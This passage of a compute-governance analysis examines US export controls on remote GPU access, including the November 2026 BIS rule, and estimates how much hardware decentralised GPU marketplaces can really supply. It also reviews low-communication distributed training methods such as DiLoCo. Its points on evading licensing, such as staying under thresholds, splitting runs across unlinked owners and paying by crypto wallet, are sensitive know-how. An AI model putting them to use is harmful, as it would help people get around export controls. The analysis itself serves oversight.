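Export controls are closer to the real concern than financial rules are, because they govern who can use powerful chips. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces them. Of the four relevant measures, only the newest requires a licence for some rentals.

| Measure | What it does or would do | Status in December 2026 |
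| --- | --- | --- |
| Commerce proposal, January 2024 | Make US cloud companies identify foreign customers and report some large training runs | Apparently dormant |
| BIS guidance, May 2025 | Warn that some training for Chinese parties may need a licence | Guidance only, with no duty to identify customers |
| Remote Access Security Act | Give BIS explicit power over remote use of controlled items | Passed by the House in January 2026, still in Congress in late July |
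| BIS interim final rule, November 2026 | Require a licence for chips in data centres that provide large amounts of computing to companies from China and certain other countries | In force since 19 November 2026 |

The January 2024 proposal was the closest to an identity rule for GPU rental. US companies selling "infrastructure as a service" (basic computing on which customers run their own software) would have had to verify the identity of foreign customers and make their foreign resellers do the same. They would also have had to report foreign customers who trained large models that could assist cyberattacks. On its face, the definition of infrastructure as a service could have covered an American renting out a single server through Akash.

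The proposal was based on two presidential orders, one from January 2021 about foreign hackers' use of US cloud services and one from October 2023 about AI. President Trump revoked the AI order in January 2025, before Commerce had issued a final rule. The 2021 order remained in effect, so Commerce still had a basis for the identity checks, but it lost its main basis for requiring reports of training runs.

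In May 2025 BIS announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system that the Biden administration had issued that January. On the same day it published a policy statement on the chips used to train AI models. BIS warned that suppliers might need a licence if they knew that a cloud company would train models for parties from China or other arms-embargoed countries, and that the models would serve weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. Commercial training did not meet that test. BIS also listed warning signs, such as a customer whose headquarters the supplier cannot determine, but it did not require cloud companies to collect identity documents.

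The statement was so limited partly because BIS had held for years that providing computing capacity through the cloud fell outside its regulations. Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces this position to an advisory opinion of January 2009. BIS reaffirmed it in 2014. A customer in Beijing could therefore use a chip located in another country, even if a US company could not ship that chip to Beijing.

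The export control law of 2018 does not explicitly address remote access, according to the Office of Senator Dave McCormick's *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act* (2025). The House version of the Remote Access Security Act would let BIS require licences and impose penalties for remote access, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries' Remote Access* (2026). Baker McKenzie's *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) notes that this would apply only where use of the item could pose a serious risk to US national security or foreign policy. The House passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026. It then went to the Senate Banking Committee, and Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility* (2026) still described it as moving through Congress on 30 July.

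### What the November 2026 rule covers

Before the Senate acted, BIS (2026) announced an interim final rule meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around limits on shipping chips. An interim final rule takes effect at once, and the agency can revise it after public comment, which in this case is open until 19 January 2027.

According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026), anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced chips anywhere in the world needs a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing to companies from Macau or an arms-embargoed country, such as China. A company counts as being from one of these places if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered there. BIS has thus tied the licence to the movement and use of the hardware,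 which it already regulates, rather than to the sale of computing time alone. That may be how it hopes to manage without the new statute.

"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 units of total processing performance. A chip's total processing performance is its speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. An H100 does about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so it counts for 989 × 16, or roughly 15,800 units. The threshold is equal to about 760 H100s.

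The licensing threshold is high for a rule aimed at remote access, and it does not match the thresholds for training runs. At 40% of peak speed, 760 H100s would perform 10^24 FLOP, the limit in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, in about 38 days. They would reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP in a little over a year. A Chinese company could stay just below the licensing threshold and still train a model that the treaty would prohibit. The rule also does not apply to a renter from, say, France or the United States, however large the run.

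How the rule applies to a GPU marketplace depends largely on how BIS counts the chips. The threshold applies to a single data centre or to "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster describe as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. The links can be digital. A company that offers many owners' machines as one pool might meet that description. If a renter privately connects servers from a hundred unrelated owners, the machines share work and may each hold a copy of the model, but the owners have not linked them. BIS seems to have written the definition for operators with several sites of their own, and companies can raise this issue during the comment period.

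The rule is also difficult to apply because it depends on what the provider knows. Under BIS's general rules, a person can "know" something by being aware that it is highly probable, and BIS may infer knowledge when someone deliberately avoids the facts. A provider who sees that a customer is probably Chinese and decides not to ask is therefore taking a risk. But when a customer uses Akash's wallet route, the provider may see no warning signs. The rule gives large operators a strong reason to identify their customers, but it does not separately require every provider to do so.

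### The Brisbane servers

The *Wall Street Journal* reported in August 2024 that a company in Beijing had begun using more than 300 servers with H100 chips in a data centre in Brisbane, Australia. Lawyers told the newspaper that such arrangements broke no law.

The same article described platforms for renting out computing on which buyers and sellers appear only as strings of characters and can pay in cryptocurrency. The Brisbane deal, for more than 300 servers, was a separate case, and somebody must have known that the customer was in Beijing, because the newspaper reported it. The deal is good evidence that a Chinese company could lawfully use a large number of restricted chips abroad, but much weaker evidence that anyone could do so without the operator knowing who they were.

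The lawyers' opinion was consistent with the 2024 rules. The servers were in Australia, which was not a restricted destination, and BIS held that selling cloud computing was not an export. The answer would have been different if the Beijing company had been on a sanctions list or had wanted the computing for military intelligence. No financial rule required the data centre to identify its customer either, because it sold computing and did not move money for others.

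Under the November 2026 rule, the deal as reported would probably need a licence. H100 servers usually hold eight chips each, so 300 of them contain about 2,400 H100s, with a total processing performance of roughly 38 million. That is more than three times the threshold, which about 95 such servers would cross. The data centre's location in Australia and the owner's original purpose in buying the servers make no difference, because the rule also covers a later change of use, according to Morrison Foerster.

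A data centre already serving such a customer when the rule came out has 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". An arrangement like the Brisbane one could therefore still be running within the grace period in December 2026. The wording leaves some doubt about whether an operator who missed the deadline would break the law by continuing or only find it harder to buy more American chips.

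BIS's new rule also makes it less certain whether earlier deployments for Chinese companies were legal. Morrison Foerster calls the rule's statements on this significant but contestable. Wiley Rein says that, before November 2026, US export controls did not bar data centres from giving remote access to users in places where shipping the same chips would have needed a licence. BIS had published that position itself, so the lawyers who held it in 2024 seem to have been right.

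The rule works fairly well for the reported deal but poorly for the anonymous platforms that the newspaper described. Suppose the 300 servers had belonged to 60 unrelated owners and the customer had paid each of them from a crypto wallet. The total computing power would be the same, but each owner would supply only 40 H100s, a small fraction of the threshold. BIS would have to show that the sites were linked and that somebody with a duty under the rule knew where the customer had its headquarters.

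### Whether checks at exchanges are enough

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Remote Access Security Act Letter to Senate* (2026) urged senators to close a "loophole" that lets foreign actors use advanced chips by renting computing power. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's brief, *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, supports the bill but criticises the Senate version for defining cloud infrastructure too narrowly. A separate House bill from June 2026 would let cloud companies report suspected misuse voluntarily, according to *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026). These proposals address access by foreign adversaries, chiefly China, through the cloud in general. They would not necessarily close the gap that cryptocurrency opens, because BIS can license a transaction only if someone knows who the customer is.

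The opposing view is that the law already puts identity checks in the right place. Coin Center, a Washington group that defends the use of public blockchains, has long argued that these duties belong with businesses that hold other people's money, not with people who write software or use it for themselves. On this view, exchanges in the United States and the EU must already identify the renters who buy tokens and the providers who sell them, and a second check at the marketplace would add cost and leave thousands of small GPU owners holding copies of renters' passports. That last concern is serious, because a hobbyist with two gaming cards is poorly equipped to protect identity documents.

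The argument is strongest when an investigator already suspects a particular wallet and can trace its funds to a compliant exchange. But some foreign exchanges are lax, and renters in mainland China, which banned cryptocurrency trading in 2021, have to buy tokens informally or abroad.

It is much less effective for finding a training run in the first place. An exchange sees a customer buy AKT and move it to a private wallet, as an investor would. It has no reason to know how many GPUs the tokens later pay for, so it cannot apply a threshold in FLOP or chips. The provider knows the hardware but may not know the customer's name or country, which the export rule depends on. Section 314(b) of the USA PATRIOT Act lets financial institutions share their suspicions with one another, but a GPU provider that is not a financial institution cannot take part.

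## Counting the GPUs that can really be rented

A renter who gets past every identity check still needs far more hardware than an average Akash lease provides. The marketplaces' headline totals include many machines that nobody could use to train a large model, so an analyst has to subtract those first. Aethir's *Axe Compute's AI Infrastructure Play* (2026) puts its network at 430,000 "GPU containers", and io.net's headline figure is 327,000 GPUs. By comparison, the November 2026 export rule treats about 760 H100s as a significant amount of computing.

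### From an advertised total to one renter's share

The subtraction works best in this order, because each step needs only the machines that survived the one before:

1. Machines that do not exist, or that appear in the count twice.
2. Machines that are switched off or disconnected.
3. Machines that other customers are already renting.
4. Consumer cards with too little memory for training.
5. Machines whose owners cannot or will not commit them for months.

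Suppose a marketplace advertises 100,000 GPUs. If half are real and distinct, 80% of those are online, and other customers are renting three quarters of the rest, 10,000 are available. If one in ten of those has enough memory, and half of their owners will commit for months, the renter ends up with 500. These shares are illustrative, but some of the real ones are worse.

Double counting happens because an owner can list one server on two marketplaces, and because some marketplaces resell other companies' machines. SemiAnalysis tested GPU.net, a crypto marketplace that advertises 121,000 GPUs. The H100 that SemiAnalysis rented was in a Montreal data centre belonging to Hyperstack, and two other cards were in Sharon AI's data centre in Melbourne. Both companies also rent out GPUs themselves, so anyone adding up advertised totals would probably count those machines at least twice.

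The number of GPUs online also changes constantly. When AMBCrypto (2026) looked at Akash's dashboard, the number available had just dropped by 4%, to 217.

The memory requirement rules out many machines, because training needs much more memory than running a finished model. In a common setup, each parameter takes up about 16 bytes, which hold the parameter itself, its latest correction and running averages of past corrections. A model with 70 billion parameters therefore needs about 1,120 gigabytes before it processes any text. Fourteen H100s, with 80 gigabytes each, could hold that and would fit in two servers. The RTX 4090, a gaming card that many hobbyists own, has 24 gigabytes, according to the price-comparison site GPU Hunt. The same model would need 47 of them, which might be spread across 47 homes.

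Speed is less of a problem. The RTX 4090 performs up to 165 trillion 16-bit operations a second, about a sixth as many as an H100. By the same measure, an A100, Nvidia's previous data-centre GPU, equals about 0.32 of an H100. An H200 counts as one H100, and a newer B200 as about 2.3.

Such conversions overstate what the hardware delivers. In *From Nominal Capacity to Deliverable Compute*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) distinguish the performance listed on a chip's datasheet from what a customer gets after overheating, faults and slow links between chips. At their own company's site in Shanghai, 80 GPUs of various makes were equivalent to 59.5 H100s by their measure, and customers paid for about 78% of the available hours.

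### The false GPUs on io.net

In early 2024 io.net was preparing to launch its token and planned an airdrop, which would give some of the tokens to people who had already connected GPUs. Some people responded by connecting fake GPUs. According to The Block's *Solana-based DePIN io.net CEO claims network was attacked in detailed postmortem*, io.net's chief executive, Ahmad Shadid, called this a Sybil attack, in which one person poses as many. Protos' *Solana project CEO says 'sybil attackers' gamed metric hoping for airdrop* describes two of the methods. Sellers offered virtual GPUs, which are software that imitates hardware, and somebody used leaked user IDs to make false machines appear on io.net's public dashboard.

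Martin Shkreli, a former hedge-fund manager, made the problem public on 27 April 2024 by comparing io.net's own numbers. He posted four different counts of its GPUs, which the news site Chainspot reproduced. He saw 7,648 when he tried to rent some, counted 11,107 by hand on the dashboard, and found two larger totals, 69,415 and 564,306, for which he could find no support. The number available to rent was 1.4% of the largest total.

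Shadid replied the next day that some 1.8 million false GPUs had tried to connect about ten days earlier, and that the team had spent days separating them from real ones. ABMedia's *io.net回應攻擊事件* (2024) reports that active connections fell from 600,000 to 10,000 after a security update. That drop overstates the fraud, because honest owners also disappeared from the count until they restarted and updated their software, but the remaining 10,000 is close to Shkreli's hand count.

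According to IO Content Hub's *Token and Reward Related News*, io.net caught fake machines by sending heavy jobs to suspicious ones and banning those that could not finish. A fake machine can report any model name, but it has no processor to do the work.

io.net still relies on testing hardware, and it runs the tests from its own central servers, according to Own Your Mind's *io.net*, an anonymous review. Outsiders therefore have to trust the company's results. Owners also stake tokens, meaning they lock them up as a deposit. Li and colleagues explain why a deposit helps, since random checks can work without testing every machine as long as lying loses money on average. If a false GPU earned $50 a month and its owner would lose a $500 deposit when caught, catching roughly one in ten each month would be enough.

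Akash was slower to introduce such checks. In a summary of its engineering work for the second quarter of 2026, Akash Network acknowledged that renters had "no trustworthy, on-chain signal" of a provider's quality or authenticity, and described a verification system meant to supply one. Renters on any marketplace soon discover a false GPU because it cannot run their software, but false GPUs mislead officials and others who only read the totals.

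Even after the clean-up, io.net's headline figure is a poor guide to its capacity for training. In *IO.net*, a review for the analysis firm Nansen, Søndergaard reported growth from 60,000 "verified" GPUs in March 2024 to 327,000 in March 2025. Only 5,350 of the 327,000, or 1.6%, were "cluster-ready", which presumably means a renter could join them together. The 327,000 figure was still being cited in 2026.

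### Akash after the subsidies

Akash's GPU counts are easier to check because its providers publish details of their hardware, and the counts have fallen sharply. Javed's annual review reported more than 1,000 GPUs in 2025, with 60% in use on average. TokenPost's *Akash Activates Burn-Mint Model to Link Compute Demand With AKT Value* cites the research firm Messari's figures for the first quarter of 2026, when the network had an average of 334 GPUs and renters used 84 of them. (Messari put utilisation at 33.7%, but those counts give 25%.) The newest count is in IndieBuidl's blog post *Akash Network AKT* (2026), based on data from Akash's own Console. On 23 June 2026, Akash had 249 GPUs from 61 providers, and 119 were in use.

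The main reason for the fall seems to be that Akash had been paying for much of the hardware itself. Akash Network's *Prop 303*, a funding proposal from September 2025, lists 456 H100s, 88 H200s, 160 A100s and 104 RTX 4090s that one incentive pilot had secured on terms averaging a year or less. The commitments came to about $10.3 million, more than three times what renters spent on the whole network in 2025.

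Akash Network's *Prop 315*, from early 2026, reports that the incentive programmes had brought in over 1,100 high-end GPUs "to date". That total is cumulative, and several of the contracts were about to expire. The proposal sought money to keep 120 GPUs (24 H100s, 64 H200s and 32 A100s) for another 12 months. Treating the 1,100 as current capacity would overstate the network's size in June more than fourfold.

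A listed GPU may also be impossible to rent. In *Akash Network*, a separate SemiAnalysis review, Nanos, Nishball and Patel report that they could not obtain an H100 or H200. They then requested an RTX 4090 and gave up after a few hours without a bid.

### Vast.ai, Aethir and Render

Vast.ai probably has the most hardware that a new customer can rent without talking to a salesperson. Its 4 March announcement, *Vast.ai Named Among Fastest Growing Vendors by Ramp and Brex* (2026), lists nearly 20,000 GPUs in 5,000 machines from over 1,000 providers, which the site calls hosts. Two outside counts show that few of these GPUs are idle data-centre chips.

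In *The Usefulness Gap in Proof-of-Useful-Work*, Basu (2026) recorded ten offers for the H100 and 20 for the A100 on Vast.ai on 31 May 2026, both in the server version that has fast links between chips. Each offer can include up to eight GPUs, so the ten H100 offers could represent anywhere from ten to about 80 GPUs. Basu also lists exactly 64 offers for each of three gaming cards, which looks like a limit on search results, so the supply was probably larger.

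In *Vast.ai Alternatives (November 2026)*, Peterson (2026) reports daily checks of Vast.ai made on behalf of Thunder Compute, a competitor with an interest in making Vast.ai look unreliable. In the 30 checks to 3 November, an average of one host a day offered an H100, two an 80-gigabyte A100, two a B200, five an H200 and 26 an RTX 5090, which is a gaming card. Peterson counted only verified hosts in the United States and Canada, so the worldwide supply is larger.

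Keeping the machines for months is harder still. The median price of an RTX 4090 in Peterson's data ranged from $0.48 to $1.03 an hour within a single month, so a renter without a fixed-price agreement could see costs double. Nanos, Nishball and Patel, in *Vast.ai*, found that a renter on the site who wants a cluster of linked machines in one place has to ask the company for it.

Aethir counts containers, which are software partitions that can share a single GPU. CoinClear, an anonymous review site, reasonably concludes that the number of physical GPUs is probably a fraction of the container count. Much of the network also serves cloud gaming, and Nanos and colleagues judged that its use for AI had "not taken off yet". There is some demand for data-centre chips, however. Axe Compute, a listed company that resells Aethir's capacity, reported signed agreements worth an estimated $835,000 a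 month in April 2026, enough to rent about 570 H100s at $2 an hour.

Render, which began by producing images for film and design, had up to 5,600 active machines in 2025, according to Disruption Banking. In April 2026 its token holders approved adding Salad, a service that runs on roughly 60,000 idle gaming PCs, as BlockEden.xyz (2026) reported. That made Render's total more than ten times larger, but nearly all of the added machines fail the memory test, and they are available only when their owners aren't playing games.

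### Spending as a check on size

A marketplace can exaggerate its hardware more easily than its income, at least where renters' payments are public. Payments on Akash are public, and they fit its later hardware counts well. Renters spent $253,250 on leases in the first quarter of 2026, according to Messari. If 84 GPUs ran continuously for 90 days, that would be about $1.40 per GPU per hour, an ordinary price for a data-centre chip.

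Akash's reported $5 million in compute spend is the total since the network began, not spending for a single quarter. Javed writes in a quarterly report that Akash crossed "an all-time high of $5 million in compute spend" in the first 90 days of 2026, but calls the figure "all-time compute spend" in the summary. The annual totals confirm that it is cumulative. Renters spent $1,384,554 in 2024 and $3,154,814 in 2025, or $4.54 million together. Adding Messari's figure for the first quarter of 2026 brings the sum to $4.79 million, and spending before 2024 could easily account for the rest. Mistaking the $5 million for one quarter's spending would overstate demand about twentyfold.

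The only figures for the other marketplaces come from the companies themselves. The table converts each figure into the number of H100s that the money could rent for a full year at $1.50 an hour. Akash budgeted that rate for each H100 in Prop 315, and it is close to the lowest H100 price that Basu found on Vast.ai.

| Marketplace | Yearly revenue | H100s it could rent all year | Advertised hardware |
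| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Akash | $3.15 million (2025) | 240 | Over 1,000 GPUs (2025) |
| Vast.ai | About $12 million (pace of early 2026) | 910 | Nearly 20,000 GPUs (March 2026) |
| io.net | Over $20 million (claimed) | 1,500 | 327,000 GPUs (March 2025) |
| Aethir | $127.8 million (2025) | 9,700 | Over 440,000 containers (January 2026) |
| Render | $4.3 million (Salad's first-year projection) | 330 | 60,000 gaming PCs (April 2026) |

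The third column is a rough ceiling on the number of H100s customers were renting, since any money spent on gaming cards did not go to H100s. It does not limit the number of idle machines. Vast.ai's figure may also be too low, because the company does not explain whether "revenue" means everything renters pay or only its own share.

The comparison casts the most doubt on io.net. If renters had used all 327,000 GPUs all year, its $20 million in revenue would work out at less than one cent per GPU-hour. Either nearly all of the GPUs sit idle or many of them are not really available. Aethir's revenue is much higher. Aethir (2026) reports more than 1.5 billion hours of computing delivered. If all of those hours fell in 2025, customers paid an average of only about nine cents for each. Renting an H100 costs many times that, so most of the hours must then have been on much weaker hardware or on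 small shares of a GPU.

### The 2026 shortage

Rental GPUs became scarce in early 2026, mainly because companies needed them to run AI models for customers. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) found that the price of an H100 on a one-year contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. On-demand GPUs of every type had sold out. When the firm looked for 64 H100s or H200s, half the providers it asked had none. Customers had already booked all the capacity due to come online before August or September.

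Scarcity affects the marketplaces more than large clouds because the marketplaces mostly rent out leftover capacity. An owner who can get a one-year contract at $2.35 an hour has little reason to leave an H100 on a public listing. SemiAnalysis notes that most rentals are under contracts of at least six months, and that AI companies were renewing leases on older chips.

Akash Network's *Prop 329* (2026) reports that average use of the subsidised data-centre GPUs on Akash rose from 59% in February to 72% in May, and projects 85% for June. Daily revenue more than doubled over the same period, from $2,297 to $4,950. If the hardware stayed about the same, most of that growth came from higher prices. Some of the capacity now goes to customers who reserve it in advance, which leaves even less for newcomers.

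Basu found that use of budget GPUs on Vast.ai also rose sharply in May 2026, from 57% to 94%, after Pearl's miners began renting them.

High prices also attract new owners, and Vast.ai's supply grew by 48% in the year to March 2026. Much of the new hardware is probably gaming cards, since people already own those. New data-centre chips depend on Nvidia's production and on loans, and by the middle of the year SemiAnalysis (2026) considered financing one of the main obstacles to adding more. Spare H100s still seemed rare on Vast.ai in Peterson's October and November counts, which do not cover other regions.

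The shortage could help a covert renter. SemiAnalysis heard of customers subletting parts of their clusters. Someone who rents from such a customer never deals with the data centre, whose records list only the original tenant.

### A low and a high estimate

The low and high cases estimate how many H100-equivalents one renter could hold for several months across the five marketplaces. The low case counts hardware that appears idle, then halves the total because some owners will not commit for that long. The high case assumes the renter can get a third of each marketplace's data-centre hardware for as long as needed. That is roughly the quarter that would be idle at 75% utilisation, plus a tenth of the rest, which the renter gets by outbidding other customers as their leases end.

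| Marketplace | Low case | High case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Akash | 15: of the 120 subsidised GPUs, 15% are idle | 83: a third of all 249 GPUs, each counted as an H100 |
| Vast.ai | 90: each US or Canadian host offering an H100, H200, B200 or 80-gigabyte A100 has one idle eight-GPU server | 670: a tenth of the 20,000 GPUs are equal to an H100, and the renter gets a third of those |
| io.net | 130: of the 5,350 cluster-ready GPUs, a quarter are data-centre chips and a tenth of those are idle | 1,780: a third of the 5,350, each counted as an H100 |
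| Aethir | 0: buyers must go through a sales form | 3,240: a third of the 9,700 H100s that its revenue could rent |
| Render | 0: gaming PCs | 0: gaming PCs |
| Total | 235, halved to about 120 | About 5,800 |

The high case is nearly 50 times the low one, and several of the assumptions are guesses. The least certain are the share of data-centre chips on io.net, whose count is also from March 2025, and all the assumptions about Aethir. The one-in-ten share for Vast.ai is generous compared with a mining pool that Basu examined, where about 3.6% of the machines performed like an H100 or better. The low case, however, leaves out the RTX PRO 6000, a workstation card with 96 gigabytes of memory that passes the memory test and that 18 hosts a day offered in Peterson's data. If each host has one eight-GPU server and each card counts as half an H100, including it would add about 35 to the low total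 after halving.

Almost 90% of the high estimate comes from two company-run services, io.net and Aethir. Akash is the hardest marketplace to supervise, but its wallet route contributes at most 83 GPUs, too few to matter much on their own for now.

If all the GPUs worked together as well as they would in one data centre, at 40% of peak speed, they would reach the draft treaty's limit of 10^24 FLOP in about eight months in the low case and five days in the high case. In the high case, they would reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP in about 50 days. Even then, they would need more than 16 months to reach California's threshold of 10^26 FLOP.

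Both estimates exclude gaming cards, and that choice could matter more than any other. Even if each of Render's 60,000 gaming PCs counted as a tenth of an H100, they would match the high estimate. Gaming cards belong in the count if a training method can split a model across small cards in separate homes and keep running when owners switch them off.

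## Training one model over ordinary internet connections

A renter who gathers several hundred GPUs from many owners still has to make them work on one model. The training times for the low and high estimates of 120 and 5,800 H100-equivalents assume that the GPUs work together as efficiently as they would in one building. GPUs connected over the internet are less efficient because the links between them are slow. For years this seemed to rule out serious training. Since 2023, researchers have found ways around much of the problem, though each reduces training speed or model quality.

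### Why the GPUs must exchange data

In the simplest arrangement, called data parallelism, each group of GPUs holds a complete copy of the model and reads a different share of the text. After each batch, each group computes a gradient, a list with one number for each parameter, giving the direction and size of its correction. The groups average their gradients and all make the same correction. Without averaging, the copies would drift apart, leaving the renter with many poorly trained models instead of one good one.

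The gradient is as large as the model, so for 72 billion parameters at 32 bits each, it comes to 288 gigabytes. Sending that over a 100-megabit internet connection takes 6.4 hours, and ordinary training repeats the exchange after every batch, often more than 100,000 times in a run. *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), by the research group Epoch AI, estimates that at a typical home upload speed of 60 megabits a second, a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 (671 billion parameters) would need about eight days for each exchange and 5,000 years for the whole run.

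Inside a data centre, the same 288 gigabytes would take less than a second to send. *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues, 2024) puts the fastest links between servers at 3.2 terabits a second. The sites in its training run over the internet had between 500 megabits and 4 gigabits a second, which is 800 to 6,400 times slower. A 100-megabit home line is 32,000 times slower.

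Delay matters as well as the volume of data. According to *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026), a signal takes a few microseconds to travel between machines in a data centre, but tens to hundreds of milliseconds over the internet. Standard training software also makes every GPU wait for the slowest one at every step, and if one goes offline, the whole job stops and restarts from its last saved copy. Even Meta, which owned all the hardware, had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days when it trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s. On strangers' machines, a run using standard software might spend most of its time restarting.

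### Exchanging less often

The best-known remedy is DiLoCo, short for "distributed low-communication" training, which Google DeepMind researchers published in 2023. Each group trains its own copy of the model for many steps, perhaps 100, without exchanging data with the others. It then subtracts its current parameters from the ones it started the round with. The groups average these differences and use the result, along with some momentum from earlier updates, to update the shared model. Every group starts the next round from the updated model. Exchanging data every 100 steps instead of after every step cuts total traffic 100-fold.

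Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025), in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, used simulations to estimate the connection speed needed to keep GPUs busy half the time while training a 10-billion-parameter model. Ordinary training needed 104.8 gigabits a second. DiLoCo needed 1.4 gigabits a second with an exchange every 100 steps. With an exchange every 300 steps, it needed 0.5 gigabits a second, which is within reach of a good office connection.

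The copies drift apart between exchanges, so the averaged model is usually slightly worse than one trained in the ordinary way. The same researchers trained models of 35 million to 2.4 billion parameters in one to eight groups and compared their loss, a measure of prediction error. They found that the penalty grows with the number of groups and shrinks with the size of the model. With eight groups, the loss was 3.9% higher than in ordinary training for the smallest model and 1.1% higher for the largest. With two groups, the largest model had a marginally lower loss than in ordinary training.

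A 1% rise in loss is hard for an official to interpret, so Epoch AI converted the results into computing power. It estimates that going from one group to eight has the same effect as cutting compute by a factor of 1.5. The compute needed therefore rises by about 14% each time the number of groups doubles. If that pattern continued, training across 10,000 groups would take six times the compute needed in a single data centre. By the same rule, spreading 5,800 H100s across 725 separate eight-GPU servers would cut their effective compute by a factor of 3.6, so a renter has good reason to look for servers in the same building.

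The 1.5-fold figure is probably too pessimistic for large models. The 1.1% gap at 2.4 billion parameters corresponds to only about a 1.25-fold cut on the curve that Charles and colleagues fitted to ordinary training. The figure for 10,000 groups is much less certain, because they tested no more than eight.

### Sending smaller updates

Compression reduces the size of each exchange. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes one of the most aggressive schemes used on a large model. The software divides the parameters into blocks of 4,096 and sends only the 64 largest changes in each block. Each change takes two bits for its value and 12 for its position, so a block needs 64 × 14 = 896 bits.

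The paper reports a saving of more than 146-fold, which is correct only against 32-bit numbers. A full block takes 131,072 bits at that precision and 896 bits when compressed. Against 16-bit numbers, which many training systems exchange, the saving is 73-fold. The compressed update for 72 billion parameters is about two gigabytes, and a 100-megabit line can upload it in under three minutes, compared with 6.4 hours for the uncompressed 32-bit update.

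Each group leaves out 98% of its changes each round, but it records what it did not send and adds most of it to the next round's changes. Small changes in the same direction eventually add up to one large enough to send. The loss of quality seems modest, although Epoch AI cautions that developers have not tested many of these techniques at scale or in combination.

Each group must also download every other group's update. With 20 groups, that is another 37 gigabytes, or 50 minutes on the same 100-megabit line. Lidin and colleagues report an average of 70 seconds per exchange, with connections limited to 500 megabits a second for downloads and 110 for uploads. These figures are inconsistent, because at those speeds two gigabytes would take 143 seconds to upload and 37 gigabytes would take ten minutes to download. The reported time would be roughly right if the limits were in megabytes, which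 are eight times larger than megabits.

This affects the paper's headline efficiency. Each round consisted of 20 minutes of computing and 70 seconds of exchange, so the GPUs spent 94.5% of their time computing. If the limits really were in megabits, the share would be closer to 62%. The 94.5% figure is probably right for the servers that took part, but if so, they must have had much better connections than a home or small office.

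### Exchanging while the GPUs keep working

Groups can also send updates while training continues. A variant called Streaming DiLoCo divides the model into fragments and exchanges updates for one fragment at a time. The updates arrive a few steps late, but a short delay does little harm.

Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, removed the remaining waiting, so groups never stop for one another. A central program collects fragments from whichever groups are ready, gives more weight to groups that have processed more text, and sends back the merged result. A 5-billion-parameter model trained this way in eight groups averaged 69.8 on a set of text tests, against 70.1 for ordinary training. Results also matched at 9 billion parameters.

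Removing all the waiting can make the model worse. In a test with two kinds of chip running at different speeds, merging each update as soon as it arrived lowered the text score from 54.4 to 51.4. Having the central program wait briefly for a few more groups raised the score to 55.3 without leaving any chip idle. All of this ran on Google's own chips and network, so it is good evidence for the method but doesn't show how well it would work over home broadband.

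### Splitting the model between machines

Even with compression, DiLoCo requires each group to have enough memory to hold the whole model, plus the extra memory that training needs. The Covenant-72B organisers therefore expected every participant to have at least eight B200s, which have far more memory than any gaming PC.

The alternative is to give each machine a few of the model's layers, as in an assembly line. Each machine processes a passage of text through its layers and sends the results to the next. The corrections then pass through the machines in reverse order. Pluralis Research, a company that develops this approach, used it in a run of its Agora system that began in May 2026. Each passage had 4,096 word-pieces, and the results for each piece consisted of 5,120 numbers. At 16 bits per number, that comes to 336 megabits per passage. On the slowest connection that Pluralis accepted,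 200 megabits a second, each transfer between machines would have taken 1.7 seconds, compared with about 0.3 seconds of computing.

Pluralis therefore built the model so that these results always lie in a small subspace, which lets a machine send them using a hundredth of the data. Handovers then took a median of 0.14 seconds. As a model's layers get wider, the traffic grows in proportion to the width but the computing grows with its square, so machines training larger models spend a smaller share of their time waiting for the network.

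It is unclear how much this reduces the model's quality. Avraham and colleagues compared their run with one in a data centre and found that theirs had only a slightly higher loss. But the data-centre run used the same compression and covered only 27,000 of the 60,000 steps. The comparison therefore suggests that mixed hardware, dropouts and partly failed exchanges did little damage, but it does not measure the effect of the compression itself.

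Gaming cards can thus train a model of 8.6 billion parameters together. But most gaming PCs would have failed Pluralis's entry requirements, which included 24 gigabytes of memory on the card and 80 gigabytes of ordinary memory in the computer. Half of the participating machines had more than 500 gigabytes of ordinary memory, so many were probably professionally hosted servers rather than home PCs. Render's 60,000 gaming PCs should therefore stay out of the count for now.

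### Reinforcement learning, where most of the work is generating answers

Developers often give a trained model a second round of training called reinforcement learning. The model attempts many problems with checkable answers, such as those in mathematics and programming, and the software adjusts the parameters to make successful attempts more likely. Most of the computing goes into generating the attempts, and the machines that do this don't need to communicate with one another, only to receive an updated copy of the model from time to time.

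*INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) used this division of labour to improve QwQ-32B, an existing 32-billion-parameter model. A trusted cluster made all the parameter updates, while volunteers around the world generated the answers. The volunteers' machines did about four times as much computing as the cluster. Sending out each new version of the model, a 62-gigabyte file, took an average of 14 minutes, and work continued with the previous version in the meantime. Answers from a slightly outdated model are still useful for training, so the slow links barely held back training.

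The model's score on a 2024 mathematics competition rose from 76.6 to 78.8, but its score on a test of following instructions fell from 83.4 to 81.5. The developers attributed the small gains partly to the starting model, which had already been through a lot of reinforcement learning.

The method matters more for oversight than this result does. Reinforcement learning is the kind of training best suited to scattered rented machines, and the work looks to each provider like ordinary use of a finished model. But it requires a starting model, which someone must first train or download. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues addresses downloaded models with a separate limit of 10^23 FLOP on further training.

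### What the real runs achieved

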